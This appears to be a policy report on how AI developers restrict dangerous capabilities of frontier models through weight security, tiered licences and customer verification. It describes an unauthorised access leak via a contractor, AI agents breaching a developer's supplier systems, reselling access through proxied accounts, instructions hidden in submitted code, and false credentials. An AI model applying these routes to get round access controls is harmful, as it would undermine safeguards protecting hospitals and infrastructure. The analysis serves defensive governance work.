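The speed limit at SL4 relies on the size of the weights file. If the weights take up one terabyte and the only connection out of the store carries one megabyte a second, copying them would take more than eleven days, which would give the developer time to notice. The same connection could still carry over 100,000 words of answers every second, so customers would not be cut off.

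RAND presents these measures as a starting point for security teams and says they are not a complete standard. A claim that a company has reached SL3 is a judgement about how well its defences would hold.

### The levels developers have reached

Eleven of the twelve company policies in METR's December 2025 comparison contain measures to protect weights, but the promised level of protection varies. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, which applies to its more dangerous models, is meant to protect strongly against most attackers, including criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and employees. It covers state-sponsored hackers only when they use broad, untargeted methods. This is close to SL3. For models it rates as high-risk, Microsoft promises protection against most cybercrime groups and insiders, which is also close to SL3.

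Google DeepMind recommends a RAND security level for each dangerous capability. It recommends SL2 for models that reach its first threshold for help with cyberattacks or with biological and similar weapons. It recommends SL3 for models that substantially speed up AI research and SL4 for models that could automate it. DeepMind adds that the whole field would have to adopt SL4 together.

SL2 looks too low for a model whose return depends on restricting its dangerous capabilities. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a commentary from the website AI Lab Watch, argues that SL3 is appropriate for current models because criminals could steal the weights and publish them.

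It is harder to find out what levels companies have reached. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says this information is not public and can offer only an estimate. The speaker also says that some weights were still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, which SL2 rules out. An undated summary of *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* puts most companies at SL2 or SL3 and estimates that SL5 could take five years of research and development. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, puts frontier companies at broadly SL3. These are all outside estimates, so a regulator deciding on a restart would need to inspect the companies itself.

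The higher levels are still some way off. The first revision of an *SL5 Standard for AI Security* appeared only in 2026. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extended RAND's levels to the techniques and know-how behind AI models. They conclude that levels 4 and 5 would probably change how a company operates, with government-style vetting of staff and limits on researchers' travel, and that some measures might need government help. They expect the burden to be lighter for weights, which a company can keep in one place.

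If the outside estimates are about right, the weights of a restricted model are reasonably safe from criminals but not from a determined state. That may be acceptable when the main fear is a small group that wants a biological weapon. It is much less acceptable when the main fear is hacking, because governments are among the most likely attackers.

### The April 2026 access leak of Claude Mythos Preview

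Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 (The Sociable, *Unauthorized access to Anthropic’s Mythos model raises AI security concerns*, 2026). Because of the model's hacking skills, Anthropic released it only to a limited number of organisations, under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access on the day of the announcement and had used the model regularly since. Bloomberg relied on documents and one anonymous source familiar with the matter.

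Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, gives more of Bloomberg's account. One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's location with the help of information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. The group reportedly did not use the model for cyberattacks, but it still had access when Bloomberg published its story.

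Anthropic told Bloomberg that it was "investigating a report claiming unauthorized access" through an outside vendor's environment. This wording suggests the company learned of the group from the report. If so, its monitoring had either missed two weeks of use or failed to identify the users as outsiders.

The reports describe people using the model and do not mention a loss of weights. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard requires the company to document how it protects weights in a partner's environment, but the forum's members did not need the weights to use the model. A company could therefore meet that standard and still have an access leak of this kind.

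David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen". Lindner reasoned that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, and that each new partner made a leak more likely. Lindner also concluded that if a random online group could get in, China must already have done so. That goes further than the evidence, since the group had a member with a contractor's access. But an intelligence service could try the same route by recruiting a contractor of its own.

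### The Cathedral intrusion and the arrest at OpenAI

In October 2026 Cathedral, a months-old security start-up, disclosed that its AI agents had got into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents exploited third-party software for sales, human resources and IT. According to Cathedral's draft report, they reached salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models. The test took place under an Anthropic programme that lets outside researchers look for weaknesses and report them.

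Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had accessed a limited set of systems, but said it never reached model weights, source code or customer conversations. Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic shut off access the same day. Anthropic says Cathedral exaggerated the intrusion's implications for national security and did not disclose all its testing, while Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum.

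Anthropic also claims that Cathedral spent days trying to break into the company's own software before giving up and turning to a supplier's, according to *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026). If that is accurate, Anthropic's defences held up better than its suppliers'. This is mildly reassuring about the weights but less so about access, since the Mythos leak had also come through an outside firm.

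The other case concerns an insider. OpenAI found a recording device behind a television in a conference room on 30 September and reported it to the FBI. The authorities arrested one of the company's engineers the following week, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). The complaint alleges that the engineer had been near the room about six times without authority to enter it. OpenAI fired the engineer and said it had "no indications" that the person had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. The engineer pleaded not guilty in November to the only charge, intercepting oral communications, according to *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng).

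Neither company found any loss of weights, but how reassuring this is depends on who might have stolen them. If a criminal group had taken the weights and published them, people would probably have noticed by now. A state would keep the theft secret. RAND reports that most advanced, persistent intrusions go on for years before anyone discovers them, and several of its national security interviewees said that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they know about never become public.

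Both cases also involve information that can be valuable without the weights. Cathedral reached messages about advanced models, and prosecutors say the device at OpenAI was meant to capture sensitive conversations about the company's technology. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain that such know-how is hard to contain because it exists in code, documents, conversations and people's heads. It includes better algorithms, which halved the computing power needed to reach a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A competitor that learned a developer's methods could build a similar model sooner and leave out the restrictions. There is no evidence that this happened in either case, but keeping the weights closed would not have prevented it.

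### How the number of partners changes the risk

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, puts the number of initial partners at roughly 50 and announces about 150 more, each of which has to meet the company's security requirements before it gets access. A simple calculation shows what such growth can do to the risk of an access leak. If each of n partners has the same chance p of a leak in a given year, and the leaks are independent of one another, the chance of at least one leak that year is

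P = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

If each of n partners independently has a probability p of a leak in a given year, the chance that none of them has one is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. With p at 1%, the chance of at least one leak is about 39% for 50 partners and 87% for 200.

The numbers of partners are Anthropic's, rounded. Everything else is invented for the example: the 1%, the assumption that all partners are equally careful, and the assumption that their leaks are independent. The answer changes a lot with the first of these:

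| Yearly chance of a leak at each partner | 50 partners | 200 partners |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 18% |
| 1% | 39% | 87% |
| 5% | 92% | almost 100% |

A developer that goes from 50 partners to 200 and wants to keep the total risk at 39% must therefore cut the average chance of a leak per partner from 1% to about 0.25%. Stricter vetting of new partners could do that only if the 150 new partners added no risk at all, because the original 50, at 1% each, already account for the full 39%.

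It is also doubtful that leaks at different partners are independent, since many partners may use the same cloud provider or security contractor, and one breach there could expose all of them. For the same average risk per partner, shared weaknesses make a year without any leak more likely, but they also mean that more partners are likely to be affected in a year when leaks do occur. The count of partners leaves out the developer's own suppliers, and the Mythos leak reportedly came through one of those. A large bank with thousands of users is also unlikely to carry the same risk as a small charity that maintains one piece of software.

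Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will eventually need the most advanced cyber capabilities. If each of 100,000 partners had a 1% chance of leaking access in a given year, there would be about 1,000 leaks a year. A programme of that size can't rely on preventing every leak, so it has to find and close them quickly.

The same risk of a leak matters much more for weights. Suppose a developer gave 50 partners copies to run on their own machines, again with an invented 1% yearly chance of a leak at each. Over five years, the chance of at least one leak would be 92%. An access leak might be over within days, but weights leaked in the first year would still be undoing the restriction in the fifth. A developer can reasonably let many partners use a restricted model through its servers, but it should be very reluctant to give any of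 them the weights.

### How much harm a brief access leak does

Access leaks are tolerable for many uses of a model. Someone who gets a week of unauthorised help with ordinary programming has taken a service without paying for it, and the harm mostly ends when the access does. The forum's members reportedly launched no attacks, and Anthropic could cut them off, whereas Meta could not cut off people who had downloaded LLaMA.

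However, the Mythos leak lasted at least two weeks, which is brief only in comparison with a weight leak. A developer can't end an access leak until it knows about it, and an intruder who behaves like an ordinary customer may be hard to spot. The forum's restraint was also luck, since nothing in the reports suggests that Anthropic prevented the group from attacking anyone.

An intruder can also keep some of what they gain after losing access. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used Mythos Preview to identify and patch 271 flaws, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. An intruder who found flaws like these could save them and use them later. The intruder could also use saved answers for distillation, which means training another model on them.

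An intruder with a leaked account could use the model to find an unknown flaw in a hospital's patient records system. Closing the account a day later would not protect the hospital, because the software would still need to be repaired. A developer with complete records of the intruder's requests could tell the software's maker what to repair, which would be impossible after a weight leak. Without such records, the developer would know only that someone had access.

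Defenders can often limit the harm from a brief leak of hacking capabilities by repairing software, but there may be no equivalent repair for biological weapons. A regulator could reasonably allow more partners to access hacking capabilities than biological ones, and require the developer to show how quickly it would detect an intruder in each case.

### What closed weights cost outside research

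Keeping weights closed makes it harder for outsiders to check a developer's claims. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) describes three depths of access for independent evaluators. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send requests and read the answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings. White-box access covers the weights, architecture, training data and development documents. The study, published by the London think tank RUSI with support from Google, drew on 39 experts. It describes a stand-off in which developers restrict access for security reasons and evaluators lack the information they need to do good work.

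When a model is brought back with dangerous capabilities restricted, outsiders often can't tell whether a capability has been removed or only blocked. An evaluator with black-box access can establish that a model fails to answer questions about cybersecurity, but not whether the knowledge is still in the weights. Xiao and colleagues could establish this for Llama-3.1-8B by fine-tuning it, because Meta had published the weights. The same experiment on a closed model needs the developer's permission. Without that permission, a regulator would have to take the developer's word that it had removed the capability.

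Researchers can develop their methods on open-weight models, and much of the evidence on removal comes from this work. But the results may not carry over to the much larger closed model that the regulator has to decide about.

Giving evaluators deeper access creates new ways for a model to leak. Hurel and colleagues list seven risks, including theft of the model, accidental exposure, stolen login details and access that continues after an evaluation ends. They recommend giving each evaluator only the access the test requires, and only for a limited time. Their framework covers independent evaluators but not government regulators, who would need their own rules.

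A sensible compromise is for evaluators to run their tests on the developer's machines. They could fine-tune a copy of the model there to try to restore the removed capability, then take away the results but not the weights. Outside researchers would lose some independence, because the developer could watch their work and end the arrangement if it disliked their findings. A regulator could reduce that problem by making evaluators' access a condition of the restart, so that a developer that withdrew access would also lose permission to offer the model.

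## Licences limited to a domain or purpose

A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can offer one model to different customers on different terms. A domain-limited licence can name the users and the setting as well as the permitted work. For example, a bank's security team might be licensed to use a model only to attack the bank's own payment software, and only from the bank's computers. The developer grants this kind of licence, which is separate from any licence a government may require.

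Developers enforce a licence partly through a contract and partly through software. In the contract, the customer promises to stay within the permitted work, and the developer can cut off or sue a customer that breaks this promise. The software can, for example, reduce refusals only for certain accounts. A contract can cover anything the parties can write down, but it does not stop a customer who is willing to break it. Software stops dishonest customers too, provided it can detect what it is supposed to limit.

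A licence can limit work to a subject, such as biology, or to a purpose, such as defence. A classifier can usually recognise the subject from the words of a request, but the purpose depends on what the user will do with the answer, which may not be clear from the request.

### One model, offered as Fable and as Mythos

Anthropic's licences began in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, which aimed to give defenders a head start before attackers had a model like Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic expected many other companies to have such a model within six to twelve months. By June the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and checking, reporting and repairing them had become the slow part of the work. The organisations that joined that month came from more than 15 countries and included suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a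 major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

In the same announcement, on 2 June, Anthropic wrote that general release would need highly robust safeguards, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. A week later it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It said it had tuned Fable's safeguards conservatively, so that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, and that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This compensated for the safeguards' imprecision but denied some legitimate users the help they wanted, a problem that licences can remedy.

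According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable at launch passed certain requests about hacking, biology, chemistry and distillation to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that lacks the reasoning ability to complete the most dangerous ones. Glasswing partners got Mythos 5 instead, without some of these safeguards.

Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that since September, anyone may use Fable to find flaws in software, but not to develop exploits, which are programs or methods that use a flaw to break in. Fable still redirects requests for penetration testing, in which someone attacks a system with the owner's permission to test its defences.

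Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the current pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, as again sharing one underlying model. Customers can get Mythos only through two verification programmes, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences. Outside the restricted fields, Fable's users lose little. On a set of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, and the difference came from tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. The previous pair had a wider gap on a coding test, at 55.8% against 60.9%. A restricted resumption is meant to produce a result like this, in which the public gets back most of a model's value and only some specialists need a licence.

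### The tiers of the Cyber Verification Program

Until October 2026, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program had a single level of access and did not include Mythos. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three tiers, all including the company's most capable models. Nobody needs a licence for everyday work such as reviewing code or patching known flaws. The terms below come from the company's guide for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program*.

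| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Maximum users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, building detection tools, confirming that reported flaws are real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests, imitating real attackers, developing exploits and attack tools | Organisations | 75 |
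| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques | Organisations | 25 |

The Specialized Access tier is for teams with permission to attack systems like those that run power stations. Operating a power station does not by itself qualify a company. Anthropic reviews every applicant together with the US government, but for the current models, Glasswing members move into the tier without a new review.

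Software enforces the user caps. Administrators count towards the total, and if an organisation exceeds its cap, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit. In the two upper tiers, an organisation can add only members of the team it named in its application. A cap limits how many people could misuse the licence or lose a password. It has less effect on the amount of misuse, since one person can run a model on many tasks at once.

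Anthropic prohibits some activities in every tier, including mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion and election interference. Ordinary defensive work rarely involves most of these, so Anthropic can block them without knowing who is asking. But a company that wants to test whether its own website would survive a denial-of-service attack will have to do so without Claude. Anthropic also prohibits any request with stated malicious intent, but this won't stop people who don't state their intent.

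The licence is also limited by subject. Biology safeguards remain in every tier, so a penetration tester cannot use the approval to ask about pathogens.

### Internal use, managed services and products

An approved organisation may at first use the models only on its own code, products and infrastructure. It needs a separate approval for each service or product it wants to offer to customers. Anthropic divides these by how close the customer gets to the model:

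- In a **managed service**, the licensee's staff use the model to do security work for a customer. The customer receives only finished work that the staff have reviewed.
- In a **constrained product**, customers use a tool built on the model but can't direct the model or see its raw output.
- An **unconstrained product** is any other product for customers, such as one that lets them type their own instructions.

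Anthropic accepts applications for managed services and, in the Defense Access tier, for constrained products. It does not yet license unconstrained products. The company has already relaxed its restriction on products once, since an earlier version of its *Cyber Verification Program*, from October, did not accept applications for any products.

A licensee that serves customers without approval breaks the terms and can lose its access, so companies have to arrange their accounts to avoid this. In Anthropic's developer console, a firm can keep customer traffic in a separate workspace that the licence does not cover. On the cheaper Team plan, the licence covers everyone in the organisation, so the firm must not serve customers from that account until Anthropic approves the service.

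### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI's cybersecurity suite, Daybreak, has two tiers of trusted access. OpenAI says Daybreak Blue suits defensive work such as analysing malicious software and responding to attacks. Daybreak Red covers advanced, authorised security assessments and controlled research into flaws, and individuals generally cannot get it.

OpenAI's tiers also determine which models a customer can use with fewer refusals. Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and some earlier models. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards under Blue, so customers need Red to get fewer refusals from it. Organisations with Red can also use GPT-5.6 Cyber, a model specialised for cybersecurity, but need another approval for its successor, GPT-6 Cyber. Anthropic includes Mythos in all its tiers and varies what customers may do with it. OpenAI's lower tier is therefore less useful to an honest defender,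 but also less useful to a dishonest customer.

Approval has no effect until an administrator enables Daybreak for particular users or projects. In OpenAI's Codex app, Daybreak is off by default, so the user must also switch it on. This should keep staff from using the reduced safeguards by accident.

OpenAI is stricter than Anthropic about outside use. It bans resale, proxying (forwarding other people's requests) and building Daybreak access into products. It refers companies that want to serve customers to a separate partner programme.

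Google's part in these arrangements is that of a distributor, since approved customers can use all three of Anthropic's tiers through its cloud service.

### Licences for the life sciences

Fable blocks professional questions about biology and drug development because of their possible dual use, according to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*. This deprives scientists of useful help. When Anthropic had Mythos 5.1 design proteins that bind to 12 targets, an early step in developing many drugs, nearly half of the designs worked in laboratory tests. The company puts the usual rate at 10% to 15%.

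The Life Sciences Verification Program gives vetted researchers access to Mythos with safeguards adapted to professional research, while the model's other safeguards stay on. Anthropic developed the programme with the US government. At the September launch, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations. IntuitionLabs described the programme as invite-only, though researchers can now apply. Anthropic's September announcement gives no tiers, user caps or list of banned projects, so outsiders can't judge the programme's limits as closely as those of the cyber programme.

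OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* limits customers' use of the programme to the research described in their approved application, which may include vaccine development, diagnostics and public-health work. Customers must report suspected misuse within 24 hours and cover third-party claims if someone uses their credentials in breach of the terms. OpenAI can suspend access without a refund. These terms cover its mainline models, and customers apply separately for GPT-Rosalind, which is for frontier life science research.

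Under a related scheme, OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, the models give selected institutions more detailed answers on dual-use topics but still block anything associated with weapons. The software limits content, so the contract has to restrict the purposes for which institutions use the models. For example, a laboratory approved for diagnostics could still get answers about vaccine design, even though asking might breach its licence.

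### Licensing the output alone

A developer can also give customers the results of a capability without letting them direct the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues for this on the grounds that the riskiest behaviour occurs when users have direct access and can try to steer the model towards harm. A user who receives only a patch or a security alert has much less opportunity to do so.

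Claude Security, an Anthropic product for business customers, works this way. The customer selects some of its own code, and Mythos scans it. For each flaw, the customer gets a category, severity and confidence ratings, and a suggested fix, which a person must approve before anyone applies it. A customer who wants to work on the fix interactively uses the models it already has. Anthropic is also working with security companies to run Mythos in the background of their products. A hospital could then benefit from Mythos through a tool it already uses, without its own licence.

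This is probably the most enforceable kind of domain-limited licence, because the restriction is part of the product's design and does not rely on guessing what the customer intends. But it does not remove the risk:

- Customers still supply the code, and they could hide instructions to the model in it. Anthropic says that it and its partners have measures to keep the model within its intended task.
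- A description of a flaw is useful to an attacker. If the customer submits a copy of a widely used open-source program, the findings apply to everyone else who runs it.
- Even a patch gives something away, because a skilled attacker can often work out the flaw from what the patch changes.

The approach suits work that ends in a standard product, such as patches. It suits research less well, because scientists need to ask follow-up questions and do not know in advance what form the answer will take.

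### Penetration testers

Suppose a hospital hires a security firm to try to break into its patient records system. The firm's tester asks a model to write an exploit for a flaw in the login page, and then asks how to avoid setting off the hospital's alarms. The tester's work is legitimate because the hospital has given permission, but a criminal attacking the same hospital could send the same requests.

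Under both developers' rules, defence includes attacking a system, as long as its owner has agreed. OpenAI defines cyber abuse to include dual-use activity "without proper authorization, or in excess of granted authorization". Anthropic describes its programme as built for defence, yet its Red Team tier is for firms whose core work is offensive. Escape, a member of the programme, says that developing offensive security tools is its whole platform.

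The agreement is between the tester and the hospital, and the tester can lie to the model about it. A developer could narrow the licence by listing the systems under test and letting the model's tools connect only to those. The tester then couldn't use the model to attack another hospital directly, but could still keep the finished exploit and use it later on any hospital that runs the same software.

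### Vaccine laboratories

A laboratory developing a vaccine may ask which changes in a virus would let it escape existing immunity. The answer could help the laboratory design a longer-lasting vaccine, but could also help someone make the virus more dangerous.

A hospital can consent to an attack on its own computers, but nobody can consent to the release of a pathogen on behalf of everyone it might infect. A licensed laboratory could also cause harm without breaking its licence, for example if someone stole its files. Some of the risk would therefore remain even if every customer kept to the licensed purpose.

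For biology it makes more sense to limit the content of the answers, as OpenAI does when it blocks weapons-related material for all its licensees. Deciding where that category begins is hard, because a vaccine researcher may need answers close to it. A developer could reduce the problem by narrowing the permitted subject. A laboratory working on influenza could have a licence for influenza, and a classifier could check which virus a request concerns much more easily than why the researcher is asking.

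### Licensees that resell access

A small security firm obtains Red Team Access for 20 employees. It then sets up a website where anyone can pay to submit requests, and forwards them all through one employee's account. To the developer, every request appears to come from a licensed user. The cap of 75 does not prevent this, because the firm uses only 20 places.

Both companies forbid this, and some of their technical rules make it harder. An API key, a password that lets one program use another, is easy to pass on. Anthropic requires its customers to turn these keys off for the two upper tiers, and will stop allowing them for Defense Access on 15 December 2026. Red Team customers must also attest that they use devices their organisation controls. These rules work well against an employee who sells access on the side, but much less well when the firm itself runs the scheme. The developer would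 then have to notice that the pattern of requests does not look like the work of one security team.

A managed service could become a less obvious form of resale. A customer might order an exploit for a competitor's system and receive it as an appendix to a report, without using the model. Anthropic therefore limits managed services to code and systems that the customer owns or operates. But the licensee's staff deal with the customer, so Anthropic depends on them to check that the work stays within this limit.

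### Whether a developer can enforce a purpose

A classifier that sees only a request x and an answer y makes its decision as some function f(x, y). If an honest tester and a criminal send the same request and would get the same answer, the classifier must allow both or block both, however accurate it is. To treat the two differently, the developer has to give the classifier information u about the user or the setting, so that the decision becomes f(x, y, u).

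The licensing programmes provide that extra information through the account's tier, its workspace and the team named in the application. Its reliability depends on the checks behind it, and it can go out of date, since an employee who was honest when the firm applied may not be a year later.

A user's actions can reveal their purpose, but only after the model has supplied the exploit. A tester who gets into the records system stops and writes a report, whereas a thief copies the records. A developer that can see the whole session may well be able to tell them apart and close the thief's account. A careful thief, though, would copy the records without the model's help, so the developer would not see the copying.

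A developer can't fully enforce a licence's purpose clause when the same output serves both permitted and prohibited purposes. It can enforce limits on which accounts have access, which activities the model will assist with and what form the output takes. A regulator that makes licences a condition of a restart should use these limits wherever possible. A purpose clause is still useful, because it gives the developer clear grounds to remove a customer and may support a claim for damages.

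Such a clause deters misuse more when the customer has more to lose. An established testing firm that misused the model would lose its access and probably its reputation. An individual with Defense Access may have little at stake, and Anthropic aims to decide applications for it within two days. OpenAI's right to recover costs from a laboratory could help pay for a limited accident, but no customer could cover the costs of an epidemic.

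## Verifying who the customer is

To treat an honest tester and a thief differently, a developer needs reliable information about both of them. Customer verification is how it gets that information, and there are four questions to answer:

- Does this person or organisation exist?
- Is the applicant who they claim to be?
- Are they qualified for the work?
- Will they use the model legitimately?

A passport is good evidence that a person exists, and comparing its photo with a live selfie helps to establish that the applicant is that person. Certificates and past work are reasonable evidence of skill. But no document can prove what someone will do later, and their request may not reveal it either, as OpenAI noted in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). A developer has to judge intent from indirect signs, such as the applicant's record and how much they stand to lose.

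Someone who lied to get approved could gain what is in effect an unrestricted model. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports a test of Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 cybersecurity tasks. For a user without approval, the safeguards blocked every task at the first prompt. They blocked 46 tasks under Defense Access and none under Red Team Access, where the model completed 34, the same number as with no safeguards.

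### Proving identity

If a 12-person penetration testing firm applies for Red Team Access, one of its account administrators has to submit the application. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, that person needs a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie with a phone. Anthropic does not accept photocopies, screenshots, digital IDs or employee badges. The firm also gives its legal name, address and business registration number.

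An outside company, Persona, runs these checks for Anthropic. OpenAI also uses Persona. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, an organisation first fills in a form and completes Persona's "Know Your Business" check, and OpenAI then checks the organisation's eligibility and suitability itself. OpenAI does not publish what its own checks involve.

A selfie makes it harder to apply with a stolen passport. A company registration number is weaker evidence, because it shows that the company exists but not who controls it.

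### Proving skill and permission

The firm must then show that it does this kind of work. Anthropic asks for different evidence from different applicants to the Red Team tier:

- An **established testing firm** needs one recognised credential. This can be a recent credit for finding a flaw listed in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws, or an accreditation from a body such as CREST.
- A **smaller firm without such a credential** needs a business registration at least one year old, public information about its services and at least two testers with offensive security certificates. It also needs a redacted work contract, a redacted test report or a client reference from the past 12 months.
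- A **company's in-house team** needs proof of the company's security programme, such as a current security certificate or a paid scheme for reporting flaws that has run for at least 12 months. It must name its leader, give its approximate size and provide evidence of its skill. It must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.
- A **government team** needs the same as an in-house team, apart from the proof of a security programme.

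Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry. A LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

These are sensible tests of skill but weaker tests of honesty, since a criminal can also find a flaw, report it and earn a CVE credit. The evidence of permission is also limited. The in-house team only confirms that it gets approval for its tests. The 12-person firm needs a named company officer to sign off for its separate approval to serve clients, but the published requirements do not include sending Anthropic each client's permission before a test begins.

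### Securing the account, and losing it

Next, the firm has to attest that it meets a list of security requirements, including sign-in methods that resist phishing (tricking people into giving away their login details), limits on outgoing network connections, and background checks. This is a formal promise, so Anthropic relies on the firm's word at this stage.

OpenAI verifies one requirement more directly. An individual who wants Daybreak Blue must register a physical security key, a small device used for signing in. OpenAI checks signed information from the key to confirm its model, and a passkey stored on a phone does not count. The extra protection also turns off password sign-in. Anyone who regains access to an account with a recovery key must wait 48 hours, which gives the real owner some time to notice a theft.

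Anthropic aims to decide Red Team applications within two weeks, though decisions currently take longer because of high demand. A firm that qualifies for Defense Access gets it while waiting. After approval, an administrator assigns access to particular users and should not give it to staff who don't do security work.

Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies. OpenAI can remove an individual's approval if they turn off the extra account security. That person must then verify their identity again and might not be reapproved. Neither company's guide sets a schedule for customers to renew their evidence, so a firm could keep its access after its certified testers have left.

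### How the demands rise with risk

| Access | Identity | Skill and need | Account security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense | Photo ID; registration details for organisations | Description of the security work | Multi-factor sign-in; API keys replaced weekly |
| Anthropic, Red Team | As above, organisations only | Credentials or evidence of past work | Phishing-resistant sign-in, company-controlled devices, background checks |
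| Anthropic, Specialized | As above | Authority to test critical systems, and a list of tasks the Red Team tier blocks | As above, plus single sign-on and malware protection |
| OpenAI, Blue for individuals | Identity check; minimum age 18 | Intended use | Physical security key |
| OpenAI, Red | Business check | Separate approval | Single sign-on |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Cyber | As above | Further approval for this model | By default, API requests only from approved internet addresses |

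Anthropic's requirements for Defense Access will tighten on 15 December 2026, when it starts to require phishing-resistant sign-in.

Both programmes have stricter requirements for riskier access. For Red Team Access, Anthropic requires evidence of the applicant's competence in addition to what it requires for Defense. OpenAI says that Red requires "stronger verification" but doesn't list the evidence. Keeping the criteria private makes it harder for a dishonest applicant to prepare the right documents, but it also prevents outsiders from judging whether the standard is high enough. A regulator could ask to see OpenAI's criteria in confidence.

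### Differential access

Both programmes choose among the people who apply. Differential access, a strategy from 2025, starts with the question of which defenders would do the most good with an advanced model. It is meant to give defenders an advantage over attackers as well as to prevent misuse.

The developer first rates the model's hacking skills from 0, meaning none, to 6, the level of a well-resourced state. If the model scores 2 in one area and 5 in another, the developer uses the 5. It then rates possible users on maturity, meaning how well they can use and protect the model, and on criticality, meaning how much others depend on them. These ratings lead to one of three approaches:

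- **Promote access** suits low-risk capabilities. The developer makes the model widely available and may help defenders to adopt it.
- **Manage access** suits medium-risk capabilities. A large software company might get almost everything, a small security firm might be able to test single flaws but not plan a whole attack, and the public would get the standard safeguards.
- **Deny by default** suits the highest-risk capabilities. A few defenders may use the model directly. Others could receive a service, such as a simulated attack by a foreign state, without using the model themselves.

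Many critical organizations, such as hospitals and water companies, have few security staff. Under this strategy they would usually get help through a security supplier, which is safer than giving each of them a powerful model. However, they would then depend on a few large suppliers, which would become more attractive targets for anyone who wants to steal access.

Under the strategy, access could also expire unless the customer renews it, or end when a particular project ends, so that approvals don't go out of date. An independent body could run the checks, which would help when an applicant competes with the developer. Both ideas would suit a restricted resumption, where the checks might have to work for years.

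### Lessons from banks and pathogen laboratories

Banks have to identify their customers, find out who owns a business and report suspicious transactions. Nobody can count the criminals these rules deter, so their effect on crime is hard to measure, but the available figures are not encouraging. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize less than 1% of the criminal money laundered through the financial system.

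The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as consultants who wanted untraceable companies and wrote to thousands of firms around the world that set up companies for clients. In nearly half of the replies, the firm did not ask for proper proof of identity, and in about a fifth it did not ask for any. AI developers should therefore be cautious about relying on business registration. Anthropic's one-year minimum for small firms helps, but a criminal could wait a year or buy an older company.

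The US select agent programme, which regulates work with dangerous pathogens and toxins, is much stricter. Laboratories must register and accept inspections, and the FBI checks each person who will have access. For the most dangerous agents, the laboratory must also assess whether each person is suitable and keep watching for warning signs. Serious attacks with these agents are so rare that their absence is weak evidence of how well the programme works.

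Checks on individuals can miss dangerous insiders. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. The United States introduced individual checks after the attack, but the scientist still had access to dangerous pathogens for several years under them, and died before any trial. Approved laboratories also make mistakes. In 2015 the Army discovered that one of its facilities had been accidentally sending out live anthrax for about a decade.

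Both systems continue checking after approval, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes audits after the first customer checks. An AI developer can record every request made through its servers, which is an advantage over a pathogen laboratory, but it may have far more customers to watch and rarely meets them.

### How people get past the checks

Someone with bad intentions may not need a false identity. *Papers at the Front Door* (Avis, 2026) relays a report by the security company CrowdStrike on a suspected hacker of South Korean banks. The hacker had reportedly asked an AI assistant to write a CV that presented them as a security researcher and listed the results of the attacks as experience. The skills on such a CV would be real, so testing the applicant's knowledge would not reveal the crimes. Anthropic's preference for evidence from public registries offers some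 protection, because an independent organisation would have to confirm the work.

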